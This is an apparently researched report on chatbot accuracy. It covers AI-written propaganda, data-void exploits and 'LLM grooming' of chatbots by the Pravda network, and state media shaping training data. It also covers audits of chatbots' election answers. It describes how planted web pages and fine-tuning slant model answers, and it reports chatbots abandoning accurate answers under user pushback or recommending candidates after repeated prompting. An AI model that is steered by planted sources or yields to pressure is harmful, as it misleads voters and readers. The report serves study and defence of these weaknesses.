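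Charlotin's total includes only fabrications that a court noticed and wrote about, so the true number is higher. Its growth could reflect wider use of chatbots or judges becoming more suspicious, as well as more errors. Calculating an error rate would require knowing how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with a chatbot, including those whose citations were all correct.

Any estimate of net harm also has to count the people chatbots helped. Bean and colleagues cite a 2023 newspaper report that ChatGPT had identified the cause of a child's chronic pain after 17 doctors had failed. Like the bromide case, this is a single case and therefore weak evidence of how often chatbots help or harm people. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies and found that language models chose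 the right level of care in 58% to 76% of cases, compared with 47% to 62% for laypeople on their own, which suggests that the models could help users who manage to get the right advice from them.

Overly cautious advice can also cause harm. ChatGPT Health gave overly urgent advice in 65% of its responses about problems that people could have managed at home. It told none of those patients to go to an emergency department, but unnecessary appointments cost money and take up slots that sicker people need. Measuring the net effect on health would require giving some people access to a chatbot, withholding it from others and following both groups for months. The Oxford trial could not do that because its participants were judging illnesses they did not have.

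## What do chatbot errors do to the wider supply of information?

A chatbot's wrong answer can harm the person who asked the question. Language models may also harm the information ecosystem, meaning the publishers, platforms, search tools and readers that produce information and pass it on. They make propaganda cheaper to write, and chatbots repeat falsehoods planted online. The models may also recycle their own errors and draw readers away from the publishers that the models depend on.

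### Cheaper propaganda

DCWeekly.org posed as an American news outlet until December 2023, when the BBC and Clemson University exposed it as part of a Russian influence operation. Its journalists were fictional, and it surrounded more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption, with a constant flow of articles taken from other sites. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, used the operators' mistakes to work out when they adopted AI. Until 20 September 2023, the site copied articles almost word for word, largely from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. After that, the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched other outlets' stories. One article carried a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

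Wack and colleagues analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in the busier part of the earlier period. Output had fallen sharply in the two months before the switch, so comparing with those months would have exaggerated the effect. The site also covered a wider range of subjects, since the model could translate Russian state media and slant mainstream reports.

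The researchers surveyed 880 US adults to find out whether the articles had become less convincing, using ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after. Both sets persuaded readers, and the difference between them was not significant. The site's credibility differed by about one point on a 100-point scale. The reported p-value implies a margin of error of roughly four points either way, so using AI probably did not reduce the site's credibility much.

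The increase in output is less certain, because the study only compared a single site before and after the switch. Wack and colleagues cannot rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time. The Hamas attack on Israel also came less than three weeks after the switch and gave every news site more to publish.

Neither the article count nor the survey shows how many people read the site. Its best-known falsehood, that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, spread because tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, including members of the US Congress. The rewritten articles probably served mainly to make the site look genuine.

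### Planted falsehoods

In January 2025, after a Russian strike on the city of Kryvyi Rih, Russian state media reported the death of a Danish F-16 pilot called Jepp Hansen, who did not exist. Sadeghi (2025), an editor at NewsGuard, which ran the chatbot audits described earlier, writes in *AI and Data Voids* that the name had previously been linked only to an obscure 19th-century immigrant to America. The false story therefore had almost no competition, a situation known as a data void, and several chatbots repeated it to people who asked about the pilot. Data voids also form in the first hours after a disaster, before reporters have established the facts, and around newly coined or outdated terms.

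A single web page can be enough to exploit a data void. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, published one page for each of 56 data voids and then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The page's content or a link to it appeared in 31% of cases. The figure was 42% when the least visible sites were excluded, which were new and had to be discovered by search engines on their own. Only 27% of the material the chatbots cited or used came with a warning, and asking in a sceptical tone helped little. These rates apply to people who already use the attacker's terms or framing. Guerra and colleagues did not test how an attacker would get people to ask.

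The best-known suspected attacker is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) cites an estimate that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Hardly anyone reads the articles directly; one of the network's English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month. NewsGuard concluded that the network was really targeting chatbots, a tactic researchers call LLM grooming.

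*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) tested that conclusion a month later. The researchers asked four chatbots 13 yes-or-no questions, repeating each question four times in Britain and four times in Switzerland.

| | NewsGuard, March 2025 | Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Prompts | 45, on 15 false claims | 13 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
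| Repeated or supported a falsehood | 34% | 5% |
| Linked to the Pravda network | 12% | 8% |

The two teams found fairly similar rates of links to Pravda but very different rates of repeated falsehoods. The wording of the questions probably explains much of that gap. Two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts were adversarial, as in its regular audits. A failure rate of 5% on the neutral prompts and 48% on the adversarial ones would produce NewsGuard's overall result. NewsGuard also counted a falsehood as repeated even if the chatbot added a caution, and it tested several smaller chatbots that Alyukov's team left out.

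Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda links more to data voids than to manipulation. All 34 answers that linked to Pravda were among the 320 about narrower claims, such as the Pentagon supervising 13 weapons laboratories in Armenia. None of the 96 answers about widely debunked claims, such as NATO troops fighting in Ukraine, linked to it. They argue that successful grooming should have produced Pravda links in answers to both kinds of question.

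This is good evidence that data voids matter, but it doesn't rule out manipulation. A network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids even if it aims at none of them. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target particular voids, but note that Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. The distinction matters most for the remedy, because blocking Pravda's sites leaves the void open. Sadeghi reports that by May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but still repeated Russian falsehoods, citing other propaganda sites instead.

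The study was also small, with 52 pairings of question and chatbot, and all its questions were in English. Sadeghi cites tests in which chatbots were particularly prone to citing Pravda in Gaelic, Finnish and the Scandinavian languages, which have fewer reliable pages to compete with it. The network seems to matter less in larger languages. In *Talking points*, an investigation for the research organisation Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Maristany de las Casas (2025) analysed 300 answers in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. About 18% cited sources attributed to the Russian state, but only two links led to Pravda. A citation is not necessarily an endorsement, and a link to an official statement may be appropriate in an answer about Russia's position in peace talks.

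More recent results also vary with the questions. Greene and Shapiro (2026) report in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, a larger, automated audit, that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work suggested. When the chatbots gave the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. The British think tank Demos got a worse result when it analysed 3,000 answers about claims from one Russian propaganda outlet. About one in six supported or amplified the claims, and another 31% used them without mentioning their source, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. The Demos figures apply only to questions about that outlet's stories, which few people ever ask.

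In a July 2026 experiment by NPR and NewsGuard, chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. The 30 questions covered 15 stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. An answer counted as a debunk only if it opened accurately, analysed the claim or its source correctly and reached the right conclusion. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six chatbots rejected the premise. Among the AI summaries shown above search results, Microsoft Bing's did worst, failing to debunk the false stories most of the time.

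The chatbots cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search engines listed them, so their advantage over search probably came from how they used their sources. ChatGPT, for example, noted that the reported number of signatures on a Taiwanese petition seemed to come from Chinese state media. But bad sources may still have had some effect, because they appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones.

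The evidence that Russian operators want to influence chatbots is clearer than the evidence that they have succeeded. Bloomberg obtained 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. They describe plans for Wikipedia-style websites on Armenian politics and for roughly 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, according to InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026). At least three of the Wikipedia-style sites went online before their hosting company blocked them. Alyukov and colleagues warn that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, so such plans are weak evidence of results.

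Propaganda can also enter a model's training data without anyone planning it. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues searched a large public collection of training text and found that 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents matched media coordinated by the Chinese state. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the match rate reached 24%. They then trained an older open model, Llama 2, further on such material. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time, compared with about 50% if the training had had no effect.

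Commercial chatbots show a similar pattern, though outsiders cannot see their training data. In a blind comparison by Waight and colleagues, human judges rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China than the English one 75% of the time. The comparison measured tone, and a favourable answer can still be accurate. But the propaganda in this case was written for human readers, and a government that controls its country's media can shape chatbots' answers without intending to.

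### When false answers become sources

Google's summary about bee-powered computers shows how a false page can become a confident answer. For the error to spread further, someone would have to publish that answer where another model could find it. *New sources of inaccuracy* warns that AI-generated errors could pollute later models' training data in this way.

Parts of this loop already exist. Sadeghi describes fake local newspapers, such as the "Boston Times", that Russian operators wrote partly with AI and chatbots later treated as reliable sources. NewsGuard has also documented Russian and Chinese state media quoting chatbots' answers to support claims that had no other evidence. A reader who then asks a chatbot about such a claim could get an earlier chatbot's error, now attributed to a news outlet.

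How much damage the loop does depends largely on how many pages people write from chatbot answers. Suppose new pages gradually replace old ones, nobody corrects errors, and chatbots repeat whatever their sources contain while adding some errors of their own. If error rates are low, the share of false pages settles at about:

**q = h + rε / (1 − r)**

- **q** is the share of pages that are false.
- **h** is the share of independently written pages that are false.
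- **r** is the share of new pages that people write from chatbot answers.
- **ε** is the rate at which chatbots add new errors.

With invented values of 2% for h and 3% for ε, copying from chatbots raises the share of false pages from 2% to about 2.3% if r is 10%, and to about 5% if r is 50%. The loop adds few false pages while most writers check things for themselves, but its effect grows steeply as fewer do. Corrections and careful selection of sources would reduce it. Nobody has measured r or ε across the web, so the formula shows which factors matter but can't predict how bad the problem will get.

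Readers can interrupt the loop by checking claims before passing them on, but many now check with a chatbot. In February 2026, Full Fact began testing how well that works. For each fact check, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and three versions of Gemini a neutral question about the claim shortly before publication and again afterwards.

In the first five months, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. ChatGPT and Grok both misidentified a video of a fire in Glasgow as footage of one in Tel Aviv. Several models classified AI-generated pictures as real, including one of a damaged Ryanair window. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake, classifying genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated. This kind of error could be especially damaging during a war, when people may have a motive to dismiss real evidence as fake.

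Full Fact did not say how many questions it had asked, so the 39 errors do not give an error rate. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had tested its service for software developers instead of the ordinary ChatGPT, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. The use of links could matter a great deal, because a model that cannot open a link may base its answer only on the question. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when it retested them. But Full Fact had published its articles by then, so Google's retest doesn't show how Gemini would have answered beforehand.

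Those articles helped. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture gave the correct answer after publication, and in other cases Grok and Gemini cited Full Fact's work. But corrections sometimes came with new errors. Grok withdrew a made-up quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and then denied that he was the mayor.

NPR reports that Wack and other researchers similarly found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. They also found that fact-checking articles in the training data could greatly improve the tools' answers. A chatbot may therefore be a useful guide to claims that people have already investigated but a poor one in the first hours of a breaking story.

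### Fewer readers and contributors

If chatbots depend on people who investigate, they could become less accurate by drawing readers away from those people. The Pew Research Center study *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the search results* (Chapekis and Lieb, 2025) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to results pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits to pages that had one.

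The summaries may not have caused the whole difference, because Google shows them more often for some kinds of question, and some of those questions need no further reading. But far more people were seeing them by August 2026, so any effect on publishers has probably grown.

Wikipedia has lost readers too. Marshall Miller of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, reported in *New User Trends on Wikipedia* (2025) that human page views had fallen by about 8% in a year. He attributed the fall to search engines and chatbots that answer questions directly, often with Wikipedia's content, and to younger people's use of social video. He worried that fewer visitors would mean fewer volunteer editors and donors.

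Contributions have already fallen at Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared it with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to the other sites. The quality of posts, judged by users' votes, did not change significantly.

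That result shows why a fall in visits or contributions shouldn't be treated as a fall in accuracy. A newspaper that loses a third of its visits can still print articles as accurate as before. Accuracy suffers only if the lost visits reduce the newspaper's income, the lower income leads it to cut reporters or editors, and the remaining staff then miss things or make more mistakes. The evidence for the first step is fairly good, but the evidence for the later steps is much thinner, partly because many newspapers were losing money and staff long before ChatGPT existed.

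The first sign of damage may be missing pages rather than false ones. If a local paper closes, no one may report that the council has moved a polling station, and a chatbot asked about it will find only last year's address. Every page it retrieves could have been accurate when it was written. Similarly, programmers who solve a new problem privately with ChatGPT instead of asking on Stack Overflow leave no public answer for other people or later models to learn from.

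### Does demand limit the damage?

Some researchers think that fears about the supply of misinformation are exaggerated. In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that more supply would change little because demand was the limit. The web already held far more misinformation than anyone could read, but most people consumed little of it, and the small minority who consumed a lot tended to seek it out. They also doubted that more convincing misinformation would matter much, since producers could already make convincing fakes and often didn't bother. Personalised messages would still have to reach people, and their persuasive effects were small. *Don't panic (yet)* (2025), by Simon and Altay, found the fears about AI and elections overstated.

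The argument works well for cheap propaganda. DCWeekly published more articles, but there is no evidence that it attracted more readers. The Pravda network is an even better example because almost no one reads its millions of articles.

Chatbot users can receive misinformation even when they want facts. Someone who would never visit a Pravda site may ask a chatbot about a rumour and receive Pravda's version in neutral prose, perhaps without looking at the source. Other people are less likely to correct the error because it appears in a private conversation rather than a post they can see and challenge.

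Alyukov and colleagues point out that planted misinformation reaches a user only if the user asks something very specific about a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards then fail. In the earlier invented case, chatbots give 250 million consequential answers a week, of which 4%, or 10 million, are wrong. If one question in 10,000 concerned a data void with a planted page, and that page got into 31% of the answers, it would affect 7,750 answers a week, less than a thousandth of the number of ordinary mistakes.

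The sceptics therefore have a strong case against the fear that propagandists will flood chatbots with falsehoods, but it offers little reassurance about ordinary errors, which occur without propagandists and can affect anyone who asks a question. Even planted falsehoods could matter more than the average suggests if many people asked at once about the same topic with little reliable coverage. That is most likely just after an attack or a disaster, or in the last days before an election, when fact-checkers have had little time to publish anything for a chatbot to find.

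## Do chatbots give voters wrong information?

In early 2024, the AI Democracy Projects, led by the journalist Julia Angwin and the Princeton professor Alondra Nelson, tested how well language models answered voters' questions, such as how to register. The models were GPT-4, Gemini, Claude, Meta's Llama 2 and one from France's Mistral, according to Northeastern University's *How AI chatbots could improve civic engagement in the 2024 election*. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that most testers rated about half of the answers inaccurate, and raters judged more than a third incomplete or harmful. Llama 2 wrote that Californians could vote by text message, which no US state allows.

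Some of the mistakes could have kept people from voting. Nevada has had same-day registration since 2019, but four of the five models gave a registration deadline weeks before election day, according to PBS's *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading*. An unregistered Nevadan who believed this in late October would have had no reason to go to the polls.

All five models are long out of date. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) point out in *Inside AI's election news diet* that most chatbots now get current information about a race from the web. Later studies found fewer false statements, but their figures for 2026 range from none to more than a third of answers.

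### Accurate answers that leave voters short

States United asked ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews common voting questions in two rounds. In September and October 2025, it found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's. In January and February 2026, it found none in 402 answers.

The two rounds covered different states and questions. The first covered six states and asked only how to register and when the primary and general elections were. The second left out Nevada, North Carolina and Wisconsin, and added questions about postal voting, polling places, candidates and vote counting. At least 79 of the 402 answers were just lists of links, which make no statements that could be wrong. Finding no errors in the remaining answers, of which there were at most 323, is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 1%. That would still be a large improvement on 7% or 8%,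 at least for basic questions.

But many of these accurate answers were of little use to voters. ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election website in only 39.4% of its answers, and Google's written summaries mentioned it in 55.6%. States United considers this the most important measure in the study because the officials who run an election are the first to publish any change to it.

Both chatbots did much better when asked for the nearest polling place. ChatGPT mentioned the official site in 88.2% of those answers, compared with 33.6% of its answers to other questions. Without the voter's address, it could do little except recommend the state's lookup tool. When it could answer a question directly, it usually didn't mention the site where the voter could have checked the answer.

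How much that matters depends on the question. The correct date is a complete answer for someone who asks when the general election is, but someone who asks how to register also needs to know where to do it, which is often the state's website. The 39.4% figure combines both kinds of question, so it probably makes ChatGPT look less helpful than it was.

The chatbots failed more clearly at listing candidates. When asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers, and Google's summaries did so in 44.4%. ChatGPT's percentage is consistent with 16 incomplete lists out of 18, so the exact rate is uncertain, but the problem was plainly common. Arizona had at least nine declared candidates, and neither ChatGPT nor Google ever listed them all.

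Everyone on these lists was running, so the lists would pass a check for factual errors. But a voter who assumed a list was complete could miss the candidate she would have preferred, and little-known candidates are perhaps more likely to be left out. ChatGPT relied heavily on Wikipedia for these answers, averaging 5.6 Wikipedia links per answer about a governor's race. The chatbots almost never linked to the state's own election site.

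States United calls this a structural weakness because chatbots search only occasionally, while candidates keep entering and leaving races. That may be too pessimistic, since the test took place while Arizona's candidates were still filing, and the list stops changing once officials settle the ballot. Even before then, a direct feed of official filings, which States United recommends, would solve most of the problem.

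### Google's switch from summaries to links

Around 2 February 2026, in the middle of the second round, Google began replacing its written summaries on election questions with lists of links. The summaries had averaged about 225 words, while the new format contained nine. The average number of links rose from 3.7 to 9.6. The summaries reappeared on a few later days in February, and spot checks suggested that Google still wrote them for questions on other subjects.

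By States United's measure, the share of Google's answers that mentioned an official state election site fell from 55.6% to zero. This exaggerates the loss, because States United counted only recommendations in the text, and Google's new format was a list of links with almost no text. The lists still included an average of at least 1.6 links to state government pages, but voters no longer got guidance on which of the nearly ten links to open first.

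The list may well be safer for a question about a deadline, because it cannot contain a wrong date. But States United had found no errors in the latest summaries, so voters may have lost more than they gained by getting the list instead.

Google's reasons are unclear. States United asked Google's AI about the change, and its answer listed reducing hallucinations, responding to publishers' concerns and making AI search easier to monetise. States United treats the mention of monetisation as an admission that commercial motives played a part. But a language model lacks reliable information about its developer's decisions, so the answer is poor evidence of what Google intended.

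### Harder questions, in two languages

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) gave chatbots a harder test in June 2026. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) describes 2,400 answers from six models about voting in ten states. For each state, the researchers asked 15 ordinary questions and five leading questions based on false or disputed claims, each in both English and Spanish. Seven of the ordinary questions were the same for every state, and the other eight were about the state's own rules or recent changes to them.

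Before marking the ordinary answers, the researchers used official sources to list everything a voter would need to know, including deadlines, exceptions and pending changes. They marked an answer incomplete if its main point was right but a voter who followed it could still have problems, for instance by missing a required step.

In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete, and 12% were outdated or wrong. In Spanish, 55% were accurate and complete, and 18% were outdated or wrong.

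| Model | Accurate and complete, English | Accurate and complete, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 84% | 60–64% |
| Grok 4.3 (SpaceXAI) | 66% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 64% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 40% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% |

Each percentage comes from 150 answers, so the margin of error is roughly five to eight points. The difference between GPT-5.5 and Gemini in English could be due to chance, but their lead over the other four is too large to be. ChatGPT users may have received worse answers than these. The ISD report names the model only as GPT-5.5, but ChatGPT's default at the time was GPT-5.5 Instant, which did worse than GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's own health test.

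Some errors could do more harm than others. Muse Spark twice gave the election date as 4 November, a day late. Some answers suggested that anybody could return another person's ballot, which can be a crime in some states. In Arizona, voters whose signature on a postal ballot doesn't match the one on file have a few days to confirm that the ballot is theirs. In at least one language, every model except Gemini gave the old limit of five business days after the election, when the limit for 2026 was five calendar days. A voter who relied on the old rule could have tried to confirm their ballot on Tuesday 10 November, two days after the deadline.

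Other errors made the rules sound stricter than they were. For Pennsylvania, each of the six models wrote, in at least one language, that officials could reject a postal ballot just because the date on its envelope was missing or wrong, although a court had ended that practice in 2025. Most voters who believed the old rule would have dated the envelope carefully. For Minnesota, models often wrote that the witness for an absentee ballot must be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary, although any adult US citizen has qualified since the law changed in 2024. This error could matter to a student whose only available witness was a flatmate registered in another state.

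Asking a second chatbot would not reliably have exposed the Arizona error. Five of the six models gave the old deadline at least once, and seven of the 12 answers to that question were outdated or wrong.

Differences between states suggest that some errors come from a lack of accessible information and others from the models themselves. No model gave accurate and complete answers to more than 70% of the Arizona questions, and the best and worst models were only 23 percentage points apart. De la Fuente and colleagues infer that current information about Arizona was hard for any of the models to find. But the models ranged from 30% to 83% in Ohio and from 27% to 87% in North Carolina. The better models must have found adequate information there, so missing information is a less likely explanation for the weaker models' errors. Each model gave at most 30 answers per state, so these comparisons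 are only suggestive.

Chatbots also sometimes left out a relevant rule that they could explain when asked directly. Like the patients in the Oxford medical trial, voters got the important detail mainly if they already knew enough to ask for it. Utah requires voters to write a four-digit identification number on their postal ballots, but in 2026 officials could still accept a ballot without it by checking the signature. When the researchers asked directly about this rule, ten of 12 answers explained the alternative. Of 36 answers to broader questions about postal voting in Utah, only nine mentioned the number, and only four of those explained the alternative.

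### Why Spanish answers were worse

About 64% of the drop in quality from English to Spanish came from omissions. Spanish answers were no shorter than English ones and usually had the main fact right, but they more often left out a deadline, an exception or an acceptable form of identification. When asked whether people can vote by post in a given state, the models gave accurate and complete answers 77% of the time in English and 42% in Spanish. Literal translation also blurred distinctions, such as the one between a polling place and a county election office.

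The models did not always search, which may be part of the cause. Only about a third of the answers without citations were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. This does not prove that more searching would close the gap, because the models may have skipped the search on questions that were difficult for other reasons.

In a later test of seven AI products, 32% of Spanish questions about voting produced a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. The consultancy Dewey Square Group ran the test for Innovating for the Public Good, an American non-profit organisation whose founder, Gardner, reports the results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026). When the Spanish answers cited official sources, only 15% of those citations led to a page in Spanish, so a Spanish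 speaker would often have had to check the answer in English.

### The October figures and the companies' objections

The same study provides the estimates closest in time to the midterm elections. In a sample from October 2026, 13.9% of the answers about how, when or where to vote were outdated or inaccurate. The errors in 5.9% of all these answers could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step.

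The researchers took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, which reflect what people commonly type, so the test is probably closer to ordinary use than ISD's questions about recent legal changes. The study's headline total of 151,872 answers covers everything collected since it began, including questions about candidates and likely winners. But the error rates for voting questions come only from the October sample, and the announcement doesn't include its size.

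Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated about one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. For example, Claude told voters in one Michigan congressional district that registration deadlines were later than they really were, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's report on the study.

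Anthropic objected that the researchers had tested Claude partly through an API, the interface for software developers, where some of its safeguards may not have been active. The objection has some force. States United notes that the consumer version of Claude answers election questions with a banner directing people to TurboVote, a non-partisan voting service. An API test would not show whether voters saw it. Innovating for the Public Good replied that Claude's answers were similar through both routes, based on what it described as an internal check. Even if the banner appeared every time, it would not correct a false deadline in the text below it, and the experiment by Yazan and colleagues suggests that few people follow links to check an answer.

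Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. OpenAI's main complaint concerned a separate experiment, in which NPR posed as a liberal, a conservative and an independent voter and asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York. All five declined at first, but after two or three prompts, four gave the liberal and conservative voters lists of candidates to consider. Only Gemini kept declining. Grok first wrote that it couldn't and wouldn't choose for the user, then offered "a simple, quick list".

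OpenAI said that the experiment was designed to draw out a particular response and did not reflect how most voters use ChatGPT. The point about frequency is fair, since Anthropic estimated that people asked for voting recommendations in only about 0.01% of US Claude conversations during one week in September. But a company that tells its chatbot not to recommend candidates presumably wants it to keep refusing when a user asks again. Neither OpenAI's objection nor Anthropic's estimate applies to the 13.9% figure, which comes from plain questions about voting rules.

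### Claims of election fraud

Chatbots have been much better at rejecting familiar conspiracy theories than at explaining voting rules. In August 2026, the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University's law school, published a test in which researchers posed as people sympathetic to claims of rigged machines and fake ballots. Every chatbot disputed every conspiracy theory, even after the researchers repeatedly questioned its replies. Lawrence Norden, a co-author of the test, told Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that this result surprised him. The chatbots often praised the user's patriotism or sympathised with the suspicion before presenting the evidence, which Norden thinks makes people more willing to listen.

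This result is far better than that of the climate study described earlier, in which all 15 models abandoned accurate answers when users disputed them. Journalists and officials have spent years debunking the main false claims about American elections, so the chatbots had plenty of good material to draw on.

The details were less reliable than the conclusions. Half of the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. About a third had a factual error and about a third had a broken link or misleading citation, so roughly one in six must have had both. A sceptical user who catches a small mistake may dismiss the whole reply. Norden said that many broken links led to government pages that the Trump administration had taken down, so not all of the bad citations were the chatbots' fault.

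Results were similar when the ISD researchers asked leading questions. The models rejected the false or misleading claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones, and endorsed it in 1% and 2%, respectively. Most of the remaining answers were ambiguous, and most of those came from Gemini and Muse Spark.

The models did worse on complaints that were harder to disprove. Only Grok clearly rejected a claim about "ballot harvesting", the collection of other people's ballots, in North Carolina. Some hedging may have been justified, since officials there ordered a new congressional election in 2019 after a political operative illegally handled postal ballots. De la Fuente and colleagues are probably right that their results would not apply to a new rumour about one county, because reporters would not yet have investigated it, leaving the kind of data void in which chatbots do badly.

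The Brennan Center also found that AI image tools would still produce convincing false evidence of election fraud.

Norden raised the harder question of what chatbots should do if a government agency itself publishes false claims about an election. In the ISD test, 60% of the citations in answers to ordinary voting questions led to government sites, and for GPT-5.5 the share was 95%. Relying on official sources is sensible for registration deadlines, but it offers much less protection if officials make the false claim. An audit that checks answers against official websites might not detect the problem either.

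### Why the results differ

| Test | Dates | Access | Places | Wrong or outdated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States United, first round | September–October 2025 | Public versions | Six states | 6.9% (Google), 8.2% (ChatGPT) |
| States United, second round | January–February 2026 | Public versions | Three states | 0% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | Developer interface, except for Meta | Ten states | 12% (English), 18% (Spanish) |
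| Gardner | October 2026 | Partly developer interface | 63 close races | 13.9% |

From top to bottom, the table seems to show chatbots improving and then getting worse. This is partly because States United did not test Claude or Copilot, which had the highest error rates in October. But ChatGPT's error rate followed a similar pattern, falling from 8.2% to zero across States United's rounds and then rising to about 10% in October. In the ISD test, about 11% of GPT-5.5's English answers were wrong, outdated or incomplete.

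ISD's results probably overstate the national error rate, because it chose its states partly for recent changes to their rules or lawsuits over them. The gap between its results and States United's was probably due mainly to the questions. States United asked when the election was and how to register, while ISD also asked what happens when a signature doesn't match. The choice of states cannot explain the gap, because all three states in States United's second round (Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania) were also among ISD's ten. States United found no errors in Arizona, which was one of the worst states in ISD's results.

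The rules for marking answers matter almost as much. ISD rated 29% of English answers deficient, but more than half of those were incomplete rather than false. States United recorded incomplete answers separately, so they did not count toward its error rate. ISD's 29% and States United's zero therefore rest on different definitions as well as different questions. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports the highest figure, from the Forum AI news audit described earlier, which found a factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections. That audit treated elections as one news subject among many, so its figure is not an error rate for voting instructions.

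The effect of using the developer interface is harder to predict. The interface can leave out banners and election safeguards, which would make a chatbot look worse than it is for voters. It can also give testers a stronger model than the free version, which would make the chatbot look better. Neither route reproduces a long conversation with a user whose earlier chats the system remembers.

All these tests also lack a comparison with what voters would have learned elsewhere. ISD advises election officials to check their own sites for outdated pages and documents, so a voter using an ordinary search engine could also find an old deadline. The British government's AI Security Institute found that people who used chatbots to look up political issues learned about as much as those who used search engines, though that is only weak evidence that the same holds for the details of voting procedure.

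Both the right answers and the chatbots change during an election year. Early in 2026, Arizona moved its primary from 4 August to 21 July, but Muse Spark was still giving the old date in June. The companies were also adding protections. On 20 October, OpenAI announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* that ChatGPT now had voting information from Democracy Works, the non-profit behind TurboVote. Democracy Works compiles the information with state and local officials. ChatGPT's answers would also include links to official sources, which States United had found missing from most answers.

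The States United and ISD tests came too early to measure the effect of this change, and the October sample could have included only its first days. The change also came after the registration deadline in states such as Texas and Ohio, which close registration about a month before an election.

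## Have chatbots changed how people vote?

A chatbot could affect someone's vote in three ways. Wrong instructions, such as an old registration deadline, could keep her from voting. A false belief about a candidate's record could lead her to choose someone else. A chatbot could also persuade her to change her choice, using claims that may be true or false. Lower error rates should reduce lost votes and false beliefs, but a chatbot that never made a factual mistake could still be persuasive.

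Lost votes and changed votes require different kinds of evidence. To count lost votes, researchers would have to match chatbots' wrong answers to official records of late registrations or rejected ballots. In Arizona, for example, where most models gave an outdated deadline for confirming a postal ballot, officials could ask people who came in a day or two late where they had found the date. Changed votes are harder to trace, because researchers would have to show that a voter's false belief came from a chatbot and that the person would otherwise have voted differently. Experiments can measure persuasion directly by randomly assigning people to talk to a chatbot, but the results apply to an election only if people have such conversations by choice and the effect lasts until they vote.

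### How many votes could wrong instructions cost?

Suppose 5 million people in a state intend to vote, and 10% of them, or 500,000, each ask a chatbot one question about how to do it. ISD found that 12% of English answers were outdated or wrong. If the same share of these answers could mislead voters, 60,000 people would get one. If 5% of those people lost their vote by acting on the answer, that would be 3,000 people, or 0.06% of those who intended to vote.

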